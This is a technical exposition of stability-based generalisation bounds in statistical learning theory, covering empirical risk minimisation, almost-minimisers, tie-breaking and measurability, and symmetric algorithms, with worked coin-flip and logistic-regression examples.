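# Empirical risk minimisation, almost-minimisers, symmetric learning algorithms and stability: the formal setup behind stability-based generalisation bounds

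## Expected risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

Statistical learning theory studies what a finite set of examples can guarantee about new ones. A learning algorithm takes the examples and returns a hypothesis, such as a spam filter or a regression line. The quantity of interest is the hypothesis's average loss on new data, which nobody can compute because it depends on an unknown probability distribution. The average loss on the training examples is easy to compute, but it is usually lower than the average loss on new data.

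Algorithmic stability is one of the main tools for bounding the gap between expected and empirical risk. Roughly, an algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes the loss of the predictor it returns. Rogers and Wagner used the idea in 1978 to analyse nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) turned it into a general method in *Stability and Generalization*. The best guarantee their strongest definition can give remained unknown until August 2026, when Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed a learning problem that matches the newest upper bound up to constant factors. The underlying definitions have hardly changed in that time.

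### The objects

Examples are drawn from an unknown probability distribution D on a set Z, the example space. In a prediction problem, each example is a pair z = (x, y) of an input and its label, but the theory also covers examples without this structure. The learner is given the hypothesis class H, the set of hypotheses it may return, and the loss function ℓ. The loss ℓ(h, z) is a number between 0 and M that measures how badly hypothesis h does on example z.

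This setup covers more than prediction. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) lists binary classification, where the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, regression with squared loss, and clustering, where h is a set of k centres and the loss is the squared distance from z to the nearest centre. The upper limit M matters in all these cases because without it a single rare example could have an enormous loss, which would make the sample average a poor estimate of the expected loss.

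A training sample S = (z_1, …, z_n) consists of n independent draws from D. It is a sequence, so order and repetitions can matter. A learning algorithm A is a map from samples of any size to hypotheses, and A(S) is the hypothesis it returns on S. Letting A accept every sample size looks like a technicality, but some stability arguments need it: take one example away, and A must still return something on the n − 1 that remain. (Bousquet and Elisseeff also assume that all the functions involved are measurable, so that the expectations exist. That assumption stays in the background.)

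Stability arguments compare A(S) with what A returns on a slightly different sample. Two such samples come up constantly:

S^(i) = (z_1, …, z_{i−1}, z_i′, z_{i+1}, …, z_n)

S^\i = (z_1, …, z_{i−1}, z_{i+1}, …, z_n)

Replacing example i of S with a fresh example z_i′, drawn from D independently of S, gives S^(i). Removing example i instead gives S^\i.

The expected risk of a hypothesis is its average loss on a fresh example, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

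R(h) = E ℓ(h, z), with z drawn from D

R_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z_1) + … + ℓ(h, z_n)]

The most obvious way to learn is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a hypothesis in H with the lowest empirical risk, assuming one exists. For any algorithm A, the expected risk R(A(S)) is a random quantity, because it averages over the fresh example z but still depends on the random sample S through A(S).

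The generalisation gap is the difference between the two risks at the hypothesis the algorithm returned:

G(S) = R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))

A positive gap means that the training loss underestimates the expected risk. Terminology varies between sources. Bousquet and Elisseeff use "generalization error" for the expected risk itself, as do Hajek and Raginsky (2019) in *ECE 543*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois. Statisticians often call the gap "optimism", as in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025).

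A small gap is no proof of good learning. It only means that the training loss is an honest estimate, possibly of something bad. The excess risk measures how good the returned hypothesis is against the best the class has to offer:

R(A(S)) − R*, where R* is the infimum of R(h) over all h in H

Hajek and Raginsky use "excess risk" for a larger quantity, the gap between the risk of the learned predictor and that of the best predictor of any kind, inside H or outside. They split it into the estimation error, which is the part defined above, and the approximation error, which depends only on H and D. No algorithm can reduce the approximation error while H stays fixed, so stability theory concentrates on the estimation error.

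An algorithm is consistent under D if its mean excess risk, E R(A(S)) − R*, tends to zero as n grows. It is universally consistent if this happens for every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define universal consistency more strictly, requiring one rate of convergence that holds for all distributions. An algorithm generalises if E|G(S)| tends to zero, and it generalises on average if E G(S) does. Generalising on average is weaker because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the mean. Since the loss lies between 0 and M, an algorithm generalises if and only if G(S) converges to zero in probability.

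Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define consistency and generalisation separately, and note that others sometimes combine them in one definition. Separate definitions are better because neither property implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis h_0 generalises, but it is not consistent unless h_0 is optimal. An example of a consistent algorithm that does not generalise takes a little more work to construct, and it also shows why the gap between expected and empirical risk needs a theory.

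### Why a sample average is not enough

For a hypothesis chosen before anyone sees the data, the gap is an easy problem. The losses ℓ(h, z_1), …, ℓ(h, z_n) are independent, they lie in [0, M], and each has mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for every ε > 0,

P(|R(h) − R_S(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/M²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two risks differ by at most M·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For M = 1, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.043. It does not depend on D or the size of H.

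None of this carries over to A(S), because the algorithm uses every training example to choose the hypothesis. The n losses ℓ(A(S), z_i) therefore all depend on the whole sample, and in general they depend on each other. Their average also need not centre on R(A(S)), because an example that influenced the choice of hypothesis is no longer a fair test of it.

*Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) gives an example in which the gap is as large as the loss permits. Inputs x are uniform on [0, 1], the label is always 1, and the loss is |y − y′|, the distance between the true and the predicted label. The algorithm memorises the training inputs x_1, …, x_n by returning the function that equals 1 at those inputs and 0 everywhere else. This function makes no mistakes on the training sample, so its empirical risk is 0. A new input coincides with a training input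 with probability zero, so the function almost surely predicts 0 and its expected risk is 1. The gap is therefore 1 for every sample and every n.

The memorising rule is an exact empirical risk minimiser over the class of functions that equal 1 on some finite set of points and 0 elsewhere, because its empirical risk is 0 and no hypothesis can have a lower one.

Every function in that class has expected risk 1 under D, so R* = 1 and the memorising rule has excess risk 0. This makes it an example, though a trivial one, of a rule that is consistent under D while its gap stays at 1. If we add the function that equals 1 everywhere to the class, R* falls to 0. Memorising still minimises the empirical risk, tied with the new function, but its excess risk is now 1.

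*Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, a tutorial by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, explains why the memorising rule does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality. For each fixed function, the inequality implies that bad samples, those on which the empirical and expected risks are far apart, have small probability. But different functions have different bad samples. If the class is rich enough, every sample is bad for some function, and an algorithm that seeks low empirical risk tends to select such a function. On a second, independent sample, the function that the memorising rule returned on S has empirical risk 1 with probability one, as Hoeffding's inequality would suggest.

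### Controlling the class or controlling the algorithm

One response is to make sure that no hypothesis in H has a large gap, so that it does not matter which one the algorithm picks. Uniform convergence is the property that makes this work. It holds for a learning problem if

sup_D E sup_h |R(h) − R_S(h)| → 0 as n → ∞,

where the inner supremum runs over all h in H and the outer one over all distributions. The absolute gap of any algorithm with values in H is at most the inner supremum. For a finite class the proof takes two lines. With M = 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a given h is off by more than ε, and adding these probabilities over the class gives at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). So with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in H satisfies

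|R(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ √(log(2|H|/δ)/(2n))

The bound depends on the number of hypotheses searched only through its logarithm. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 as before, a class of a million hypotheses raises the bound from 0.043 to about 0.094.

For infinite classes of binary classifiers, the standard measure of size is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The memorising rule's class can produce every labelling of any finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite and uniform convergence fails.

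Uniform convergence is often a stronger guarantee than anyone needs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives a VC bound for networks of threshold units and notes that it is informative only when the number of examples is at least of the order of the number of parameters. Many deep networks have far more parameters than examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet they generalise on natural data. A VC bound rests on a worst-case count over the whole class, so it does not depend on which solutions training reaches.

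Hoeffding's inequality directly bounds the gap between expected and empirical risk for an algorithm that always returns the same hypothesis h_0, even if uniform convergence fails over the class containing h_0. Rakhlin and colleagues treat this constant algorithm as the extreme case of stability and ask how much an algorithm's output can vary with the sample while still allowing a bound on the gap.

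The other response is to study the algorithm rather than the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff aim to bound the probability that |G(S)| exceeds ε for a particular algorithm, rather than the probability that the supremum over the class does. They do this because an algorithm may never explore most of its class, and there may be no good way to describe the class. The classic example is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts from the k closest training points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a stability argument can handle this rule but uniform convergence cannot, because the rule's effective class has unbounded complexity.

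Stability theorems are less general than uniform convergence theorems. A uniform convergence theorem covers every algorithm that works within the class, while a stability theorem requires someone to check that the particular algorithm is stable. Still, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only widely used technique for proving generalisation bounds besides uniform convergence.

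### A coin that can be worked out by hand

Coin flips illustrate these definitions in a setting where every quantity has a closed form. Each example z is a fair coin flip, equal to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. A hypothesis is a number h in [0, 1], the prediction for the next flip, and the loss is (h − z)², so M = 1. The algorithm returns the sample mean, A(S) = z̄ = (z_1 + … + z_n)/n.

The expected risk of a fixed prediction h is

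R(h) = ½h² + ½(1 − h)² = (h − ½)² + ¼

The best prediction is therefore h = ½, and its risk is R* = 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip.

For the empirical risk, expand the square and use the fact that z² = z when z is 0 or 1:

R_S(h) = h² − 2h·z̄ + z̄ = (h − z̄)² + z̄(1 − z̄)

The first term vanishes at h = z̄, so the sample mean is the unique empirical risk minimiser. Its empirical risk is z̄(1 − z̄), which equals ¼ − (z̄ − ½)². Its expected risk is ¼ + (z̄ − ½)². Subtracting gives the gap for each individual sample:

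G(S) = 2(z̄ − ½)²

The further the sample mean is from ½, the worse the prediction does on new flips and the better it does on the old ones. Both effects widen the gap between expected and empirical risk.

Across samples, z̄ has mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), so the mean of (z̄ − ½)² is 1/(4n), or 0.025 at n = 10. For that n, the mean expected risk is 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275, the mean empirical risk is 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225, and the mean gap is 0.05. In general, the mean gap is 1/(2n) and the mean excess risk is 1/(4n). Both tend to zero as n grows, so for this coin the sample mean is consistent and generalises.

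The average hides a good deal of variation between samples. For ten flips the possibilities are:

| Heads in 10 flips | Probability | Empirical risk | Expected risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.410 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.234 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.088 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.020 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

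About one sample in 500 is all heads or all tails. On these samples, the algorithm fits the data perfectly, yet no hypothesis in the class predicts worse. Bounds on the mean gap do not rule out such samples, so high-probability bounds are a separate and harder subject.

The dependence between training losses is easiest to see with two flips. If the flips agree, the sample mean equals both of them and both losses are 0. If they differ, the mean is ½ and both losses are 0.25. So each loss determines the other, although the flips are independent.

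A formula due to Bradley Efron gives an independent check on the figure of 0.05. The University of Michigan course notes *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* also credit him with the term "optimism". For squared loss, the mean gap equals 2/n times the sum, over the training examples, of the covariance between each observed response and its prediction. Here every prediction is z̄, whose covariance with a single flip z_i is 1/(4n). The n covariances add up to ¼, and multiplying by 2/n gives 1/(2n) again. NTNU's lecture notes *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* interpret the formula as a measure of how strongly each response affects its own prediction, which is close to the idea of stability. If a prediction is fixed in advance, the covariances are all zero, and so is the mean gap.

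The coin also allows a direct comparison of the two responses. For any h in [0, 1], the difference R(h) − R_S(h) is (½ − z̄)(1 − 2h). Its largest absolute value is |z̄ − ½|, reached at h = 0 and h = 1, which the sample mean almost never returns. Uniform convergence holds, but the quantity it controls averages about 0.123 at n = 10, while the sample mean's average gap is 0.05. The ratio between them grows with n, because |z̄ − ½| shrinks like 1/√n and the sample mean's gap shrinks like 1/n. At a thousand flips the two averages are roughly 0.0126 and 0.0005.

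## When no exact minimiser exists: almost-minimisers of the empirical risk

For the coin, exactly one hypothesis has the lowest empirical risk, so "the empirical risk minimiser" is unambiguous. In general it is not. A learning algorithm A performs ERM if, on every sample S,

R_S(A(S)) = inf R_S(h), with the infimum over all h in H

The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, and the set need not contain it. The positive numbers, for example, have infimum 0 but no smallest member. So there may be samples on which no hypothesis satisfies the equation, and A has nothing to return. On other samples many hypotheses may satisfy it, and A needs a further rule to pick one. Even if every sample has a minimiser, the map from each sample to the chosen minimiser can be so irregular that the mean expected risk E R(A(S)) does not exist.

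The MIT lecture slides *Learning Theory* (2004) connect the first two difficulties to Jacques Hadamard's definition of a well-posed problem, one whose solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. ERM can fail all three conditions. Stability theory is mostly about the third, but its theorems apply only once existence and uniqueness have been dealt with in some way.

### Existence

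In the coin example, a minimiser may not exist if H is the open interval (0, 1), chosen perhaps to rule out predictions of complete certainty. On a sample of ten heads, the empirical risk of h is (1 − h)², which gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. Samples that contain both heads and tails still have a minimiser, the sample mean. Whether a minimiser exists can therefore depend on the sample, but a learning algorithm has to return a hypothesis for every sample.

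With the 0–1 loss used in classification, an exact minimiser always exists, because the empirical risk on n examples can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, and any non-empty set of such values has a smallest member. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013) make this observation in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* and add that regression and more general losses may require almost-minimisers.

A hypothesis h in H is an almost-minimiser with slack ε if

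R_S(h) ≤ inf R_S + ε

Such a hypothesis exists for every ε > 0, provided H is non-empty and the infimum is finite. Since the infimum is the greatest lower bound, the larger number inf R_S + ε is not a lower bound, so some hypothesis has empirical risk below it. The argument fails at ε = 0 because inf R_S is itself a lower bound.

If the loss lies between 0 and M, the empirical risk has a finite infimum, so almost-minimisers exist. They may not exist if the loss has no lower bound. In density estimation, for example, h is a probability density and the loss is −log h(z). If H contains densities with arbitrarily tall spikes at all the training points, the infimum of the empirical risk is minus infinity, and no hypothesis has an empirical risk within a finite distance of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a bounded loss throughout.

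### A logistic loss that never reaches zero

The standard example of a missing minimiser comes from logistic regression. A classifier with a single weight w gives input x the score wx, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−ywx)), with natural logarithms. Let the sample consist of one example, x = 1 with label +1. The empirical risk is then

R_S(w) = log(1 + e^(−w))

This is positive for every w, and it falls towards 0 as w grows. Its infimum is 0, and no weight attains it. To find the almost-minimisers, solve log(1 + e^(−w)) ≤ ε for w:

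e^(−w) ≤ e^ε − 1, that is, w ≥ −ln(e^ε − 1)

For ε = 0.01 the threshold is about 4.6. The weight w = 5 qualifies, with a loss of 0.0067. So does w = 500, whose loss is about 7 × 10^(−218). (In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 1 + e^(−w) rounds to 1 once w passes about 37, so a program that evaluates the formula as written will find any number of "exact" minimisers.)

If the sign of x matches the label in every example, increasing w lowers every loss towards 0, so adding more examples of this kind does not produce a minimiser. A single contradictory label does. For example, with nine positive examples and one negative, all at x = 1, the empirical risk has a unique minimiser at w = ln 9, or about 2.2.

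Whether the choice among almost-minimisers matters for new data depends on the distribution of the data. If the label at x = 1 is always +1, both w = 5 and w = 500 predict it almost perfectly. If the label is +1 with probability 0.9, the best weight is ln 9, with expected risk 0.325. But about 35% of samples of size ten contain only positive labels, so their empirical risk has no minimiser. On those samples w = 5 and w = 500 are again both almost-minimisers with slack 0.01, but their expected risks are 0.51 and 50. The second risk can be this large only because the logistic loss has no upper limit M.

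So "ERM" refers to a family of algorithms, and two of them can return parameters that are arbitrarily far apart. Restricting w to [−10, 10] would restore a minimiser, but on an all-positive sample it would be w = 10, a value that depends on the chosen bound. Adding a penalty such as λw² also gives a unique solution, and amounts to deliberately accepting an empirical risk above the infimum.

### Ties and measurable choices

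When several hypotheses tie for the lowest empirical risk, ERM may, by the usual convention, return any of them. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, gives the example of a linear regression whose inputs include a person's height in both metres and inches. A weight of 1 on metres and 0 on inches gives the same predictions as a weight of 0 on metres and 0.0254 on inches, as do infinitely many combinations of the two. The parameters are therefore not unique, but this doesn't matter to anyone who only wants predictions on similar data.

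The tie between the memorising rule and the function that equals 1 everywhere is more serious, because the first has excess risk 1 and the second has 0. Anyone stating a theorem about "ERM" therefore has to specify whether it holds for every way of breaking ties or only for particular ones. One alternative is to study the whole set of minimisers. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability of non-unique convex Empirical Risk* (2026) does this for convex losses, assuming that the set is non-empty for every dataset, so a minimiser always exists but may not be unique.

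Measurability can fail even when H contains only two hypotheses. Let z be uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose the first hypothesis has loss 0 everywhere, and the second has loss 0 on [0, ½] and loss 1 above ½. They tie whenevery training example lies in [0, ½]. Let V be a subset of [0, ½] to which no length can be assigned (such sets exist, given the axiom of choice), and suppose the algorithm breaks ties by returning the second hypothesis if z_1 is in V and the first otherwise. This algorithm is exact ERM on every sample. But in a tie, the expected risk of the hypothesis it returns is ½ if z_1 is in V and 0 otherwise, so the average over samples is undefined.

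This tie-breaking rule is artificial, and always preferring the first hypothesis avoids the problem here. In a large hypothesis class, it can be harder to show that a measurable choice exists. Villa and colleagues make measurability part of the definition of a learning algorithm and warn that a measurable exact minimiser may not exist.

Almost-minimisers can deal with all three difficulties together. If H is countable, we can list its members in a fixed order and, on each sample, return the first one whose slack is at most ε. For ε > 0 such a member always exists, the order makes the choice unique, and the resulting map is measurable because it involves only countably many comparisons between measurable functions. The same method works for the logistic example, even though the weights form a continuum, because the empirical risk is continuous in w and listing the rational weights is therefore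 enough.

### How much almost-minimisers can disagree

The weights 5 and 500 are far apart as numbers, but their losses on the example x = 1, y = +1 differ by less than 0.01. In *Stability Properties of Empirical Risk Minimization over Donsker Classes*, Caponnetto and Rakhlin (2006) define the distance between two hypotheses as the standard deviation, under D, of the difference between their losses. The diameter of the set of almost-minimisers is the largest distance between two of them, or the supremum if there is no largest.

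Caponnetto and Rakhlin's theorem applies to Donsker classes, in which the scaled errors √n·(R_S(h) − R(h)), taken over all hypotheses together, converge to a Gaussian process. A class of losses with values 0 and 1 has this property under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. They prove that the diameter converges to zero in probability if the slack shrinks faster than 1/√n. They use outer probability, which assigns a value even to non-measurable events and so avoids the problem above. The theorem holds even if several very different hypotheses share the lowest expected risk.

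A two-hypothesis example shows that the rate cannot be relaxed. Let H consist of "always heads" and "always tails", with loss 1 for a wrong prediction. For a fair coin, both have expected risk ½, and the distance between them is 1. If q of the n flips are heads, their empirical risks differ by 2|q − n/2|/n, which is typically of order 1/√n. With a slack of that size, both hypotheses are often almost-minimisers, but with a much smaller slack they rarely are. For 10,000 flips, the probability that both are almost-minimisers is about 0.69 with slack 0.01 and about 0.008 with slack 0.0001.

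### The definitions in use

"Almost-minimiser" describes one hypothesis on one sample. Theorems about growing n need a condition on the algorithm, and different authors have chosen different ones.

Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2006), in *Learning theory*, use "almost-ERM" when the minimiser does not exist. Their main result links the consistency of ERM to leave-one-out stability. The 2004 slides state the equivalence for almost-ERM, but sketch the key step only for exact minimisation of both the empirical and the expected risk. Leave-one-out arguments multiply the slack by n, so they need it to shrink faster than 1/n. Rakhlin and colleagues write their 2005 proofs for exact minimisers "for the sake of clarity" and remark that the results also hold for almost-minimisers, without giving a rate.

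Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term asymptotic empirical risk minimiser (AERM) and define it through the slack the algorithm actually uses on S:

Δ(S) = R_S(A(S)) − inf R_S

They distinguish three strengths, each with a rate ε_n that decreases to zero. Villa and colleagues state a fourth version, the uniform AERM, in terms of probabilities.

| Condition | What it requires of Δ(S) |
|---|---|
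| Exact ERM | Δ(S) = 0 on every sample |
| Always AERM | Δ(S) ≤ ε_n on every sample of size n |
| Universally AERM | E Δ(S) ≤ ε_n under every distribution, with one rate for all |
| Uniform AERM | for each ε > 0, P(Δ(S) > ε) → 0, uniformly over distributions |
| AERM under D | E Δ(S) ≤ ε_n under the single distribution D |

For a bounded loss, each condition in the table implies the ones below it, and the universal and uniform versions are equivalent. One direction follows from Markov's inequality, P(Δ(S) > ε) ≤ E Δ(S)/ε. The other follows from E Δ(S) ≤ ε + M·P(Δ(S) > ε), which holds because Δ(S) never exceeds M. The conversion can weaken the guarantee considerably. For example, if the average slack is 0.001, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the slack is at most 0.02 with probability at least 0.95.

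The coin with squared loss shows that the three strengths of AERM are different. An algorithm that always predicts 1 is an AERM under the distribution that always produces heads, since its slack there is zero. On a general sample its slack is (1 − z̄)², which stays near ¼ for a fair coin, so it is not universally an AERM. A second algorithm returns the sample mean, except that it returns 0 when exactly half the flips are heads. Its slack on those balanced samples is ¼, however large n is, so it is not always an AERM. But for any coin, the probability of a balanced sample is at most √(2/(πn)). The average slack is therefore at most about 0.2/√n under every distribution, and the algorithm is universally an AERM.

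None of these conditions fixes how fast the slack shrinks, which is a problem for the claim by Villa and colleagues that a leave-one-out stability theorem for ERM in classification also holds for AERMs. Suppose the hypotheses are again "always heads" and "always tails", and an algorithm follows the majority except when the two empirical risks are within 1/√n of each other. In those near-ties it returns "always heads" if the number of heads is even and "always tails" if it is odd. Its slack never exceeds 1/√n, so it is always an AERM. But removing one head from a near-tied sample with an even number of heads makes the count odd, so the prediction almost always flips and the loss on the removed example jumps from 0 to 1. For a fair coin, near-ties make up about two thirds of large samples, so the algorithm is not stable and the claim needs a condition on how fast the slack shrinks.

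### When no hypothesis attains the lowest expected risk

The expected risk can lack a minimiser too. If the label in the logistic example is always +1, then R(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)), so R* = 0 and no weight attains it.

Either the expected risk or the empirical risk can have a minimiser when the other has none. For a fair coin and predictions in (0, 1), the expected risk has its minimum at ½, but an all-heads sample has no empirical minimiser. For the reverse case, let x be uniform on [0, 1] with label 1, and let H contain the classifiers that predict 1 when x ≥ a, for all a > 0. The expected 0–1 risk is a, so its infimum is 0, which no classifier in H attains. With probability one, however, the smallest training input is positive, and setting a equal to it gives empirical risk 0.

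Proofs get around a missing best hypothesis by comparing A(S) with a fixed hypothesis that is nearly as good. Sutherland's notes use an arbitrary comparator h in H and split the difference in expected risk into three parts, which for an almost-minimiser become

R(A(S)) − R(h) = G(S) + [R_S(A(S)) − R_S(h)] + [R_S(h) − R(h)]

The first part is the generalisation gap. The second is at most Δ(S), because R_S(h) is no lower than the infimum; for an exact minimiser it is at most 0. The third has mean zero, provided h is chosen without looking at the sample. Taking expectations gives

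E R(A(S)) − R(h) ≤ E G(S) + E Δ(S)

Now choose h so that R(h) ≤ R* + η for some η > 0. Such an h exists for the same reason that almost-minimisers of the empirical risk do. The mean excess risk is then at most E G(S) + E Δ(S) + η. Nothing else in the bound depends on η, so η can go to zero while n stays fixed:

E R(A(S)) − R* ≤ E G(S) + E Δ(S)

For the fair coin and the sample mean, the left side is 1/(4n) and the right side is 1/(2n). The excess risk is never negative, so the inequality also implies that the mean gap of an almost-minimiser is at least −E Δ(S).

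For a high-probability version, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the third part by M·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ for each fixed h. This bound does not depend on h, but the set of samples on which it fails does, and that set may change as η shrinks. We can still let η tend to 0. For each η, the samples on which the excess risk exceeds G(S) + Δ(S) + M·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) + η have probability at most δ. These sets grow as η decreases, so the probability of their union is the limit of their probabilities, which is also at most δ.

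Some published proofs skip this step. *On Stability and Concentration of Measure* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2004) describes ERM as minimising or "ε-minimising" the empirical risk, then assumes that some f* attains the lowest expected risk and subtracts its loss from every loss in the class. The returned hypothesis then has expected risk at least 0 and empirical risk at most 0, so its shifted gap cannot be negative. The second inequality is guaranteed only for exact minimisers. With slack ε_n and a comparator within η of the best, the two bounds become −η and ε_n, and the shifted gap is at least −(η + ε_n). The paper's argument needs only the limit, so it still holds if the slack tends to zero.

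## Symmetric algorithms: what ignoring the order of the data provides

An algorithm that has to pick one hypothesis from many minimisers or almost-minimisers may base its choice on the order of the examples. The artificial tie-breaking rule that made an expectation undefined did this, because its choice depended on z_1. The empirical risk is a sum, so it does not depend on the order of the examples. An algorithm is symmetric if its output does not depend on the order either. Rakhlin and colleagues assume symmetry throughout, because it allows an argument about one training example to apply to all n.

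A deterministic algorithm A is symmetric if, for every sample and every permutation π of the positions 1, …, n,

A(z_1, …, z_n) = A(z_π(1), …, z_π(n))

A symmetric algorithm's output depends only on which examples occur in the data and how often. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, call this information the histogram of the data. For n coin flips, it is the number of heads.

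A randomised algorithm also takes a random seed ξ, drawn independently of the sample. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) uses this notation for deterministic algorithms too, since they ignore ξ. A randomised algorithm is symmetric if, for a fixed sample, the distribution of its output over the random seed is the same for every ordering of the sample. For a fixed seed, the output may still depend on the order.

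### Six algorithms on two flips

Two flips with different outcomes are enough to test the definition of a symmetric algorithm. In the table, both versions of ERM choose between the hypotheses 0 and 1, which have equal empirical risk on these samples. For the nearest-neighbour rule, both training points are equally close. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts at ½ and moves the prediction halfway towards each flip in turn, which is a gradient step on the squared loss with step size ¼.

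| Algorithm | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | ½ | ½ | yes |
| ERM, ties go to the hypothesis ranked first (here 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| ERM, ties go to the hypothesis equal to z_1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Nearest neighbour, ties go to the lower index | 1 | 0 | no |
| One pass of SGD in the given order | 3/8 | 5/8 | no |
| One pass of SGD in random order | 3/8 or 5/8, equally likely | 3/8 or 5/8, equally likely | yes |

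ERM by exhaustive search is symmetric only if its choice among minimisers doesn't depend on the order of the data. Suzuki and Wang list it as symmetric because the empirical risk is symmetric, but this shows only that the set of minimisers is. If ties are broken using the first data point, z_1, reordering the data can change which minimiser the algorithm returns.

If the inputs have a continuous distribution, exact ties in distance usually have probability zero, so the nearest-neighbour rule agrees almost surely with a symmetric one. That is enough for statements about expectations, but not for statements that must hold for every possible sample.

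The step sizes can determine whether the result of an SGD pass depends on the order of the data. With step size 1/(2t) at flip t, the prediction after each flip is the mean of the flips so far, so a pass in the given order returns the sample mean and is symmetric. Most step sizes don't make the pass symmetric. Suzuki and Wang note that methods based on the full gradient are symmetric if they start from a fixed point, because each step depends on the data only through a sum.

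Whether SGD counts as symmetric depends on how symmetry is defined. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes it as not symmetric, since the order of the examples it actually processes matters. A passage by Bian and Barber, quoted in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026), counts SGD as symmetric if it draws its data points uniformly at random. They mean symmetry in distribution, over the random choice of sequence.

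### One example can stand for all

If the examples are independent draws from D and A is symmetric, then E ℓ(A(S), z_i) is the same for every i. To prove this, let T be the sample S with examples 1 and i exchanged.

1. T has the same distribution as S, so E ℓ(A(S), z_i) equals the expected loss of A(T) on the example in position i of T. That example is z_1, so the value is E ℓ(A(T), z_1).
2. T is a reordering of S, so A(T) = A(S) by symmetry, and the value is E ℓ(A(S), z_1).

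The first step needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable but not independent. For a randomised algorithm, the same proof works once we average the loss over the random seed.

It follows that the mean empirical risk E R_S(A(S)), an average of n expectations, equals the single expectation E ℓ(A(S), z_1). Rakhlin and colleagues use this to express the mean gap in terms of the loss at one example. The equality holds only on average over samples. For example, when seven of ten flips are heads, the sample mean has loss 0.09 on each head and 0.49 on each tail, but averaged over all samples, its loss on each flip is 0.225.

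Variances simplify in the same way. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of any function F of independent examples by the effect of replacing them one at a time:

Var F(S) ≤ ½ · Σ_i E[F(S) − F(S^(i))]²

If F is symmetric, the n terms are equal, and the bound is n/2 times the first one. For the mean of n fair flips, each term is 1/(2n²), so the bound is 1/(4n), which is exactly the variance. When A is symmetric, the gap G(S) is a symmetric function of the sample, so

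Var G(S) ≤ (n/2) · E[G(S) − G(S^(1))]²

The variance of the gap therefore vanishes if replacing one example changes the gap by o(1/√n) in root mean square.

Symmetry also limits how many hypotheses a deterministic algorithm can return. There are 2^n sequences of n flips but only n + 1 possible numbers of heads, so a deterministic symmetric algorithm has at most n + 1 outputs on samples of size n, however large H is. The finite-class bound applies to this set of outputs. For n = 1,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to about 0.073. An order-dependent algorithm might have 2^n outputs, in which case the bound is about 0.59 for n = 1,000 and stays above 0.58 for every n.

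Suzuki and Wang extend this kind of counting to any countable example space. Their bound depends on the Rényi entropy of D, which measures how evenly D spreads its probability, and does not depend on H. Data on a computer always come from a countable set, as they point out, but the bound is little help with the memorising rule. If the rule's inputs are uniform over the 2^64 values that 64 bits can encode, the gap stays close to 1 until the sample size approaches 10^19.

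### The rule "predict z_1"

The simplest algorithm that breaks the argument returns the first flip, A(S) = z_1, and ignores the rest. Its loss on example 1 is always 0. On any other example the loss is 1 when the two flips differ, so the expected loss there is ½. The mean empirical risk is

(1/n) · [0 + (n − 1) · ½] = ½ − 1/(2n)

The expected risk is ½, so the mean gap is 1/(2n). The sample mean has the same mean gap, although it predicts new flips much better.

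No single example gives the right mean gap, since a calculation based on example 1 gives ½ and one based on example 2 gives 0. The variance shortcut, which multiplies one term of the Efron–Stein sum by n, fails in the same way. The full sum correctly gives ¼, the variance of z_1, and all of it comes from the first term. Multiplying that term by n gives n/4, a valid but useless bound, while using the second term gives 0, which is not a valid bound.

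Definitions of stability that refer to one position have the same problem. Rakhlin and colleagues define average stability through the replacement of z_1 alone, which is correct for the symmetric algorithms they study. This quantity is ½ for "predict z_1" but 0 for the equally poor rule "predict z_2". Their definition of uniform stability also replaces only the first example. That is enough for a symmetric algorithm, because a supremum over all samples covers every position. For "predict z_2" the definition gives 0, even though replacing the second flip can change the loss by 1.

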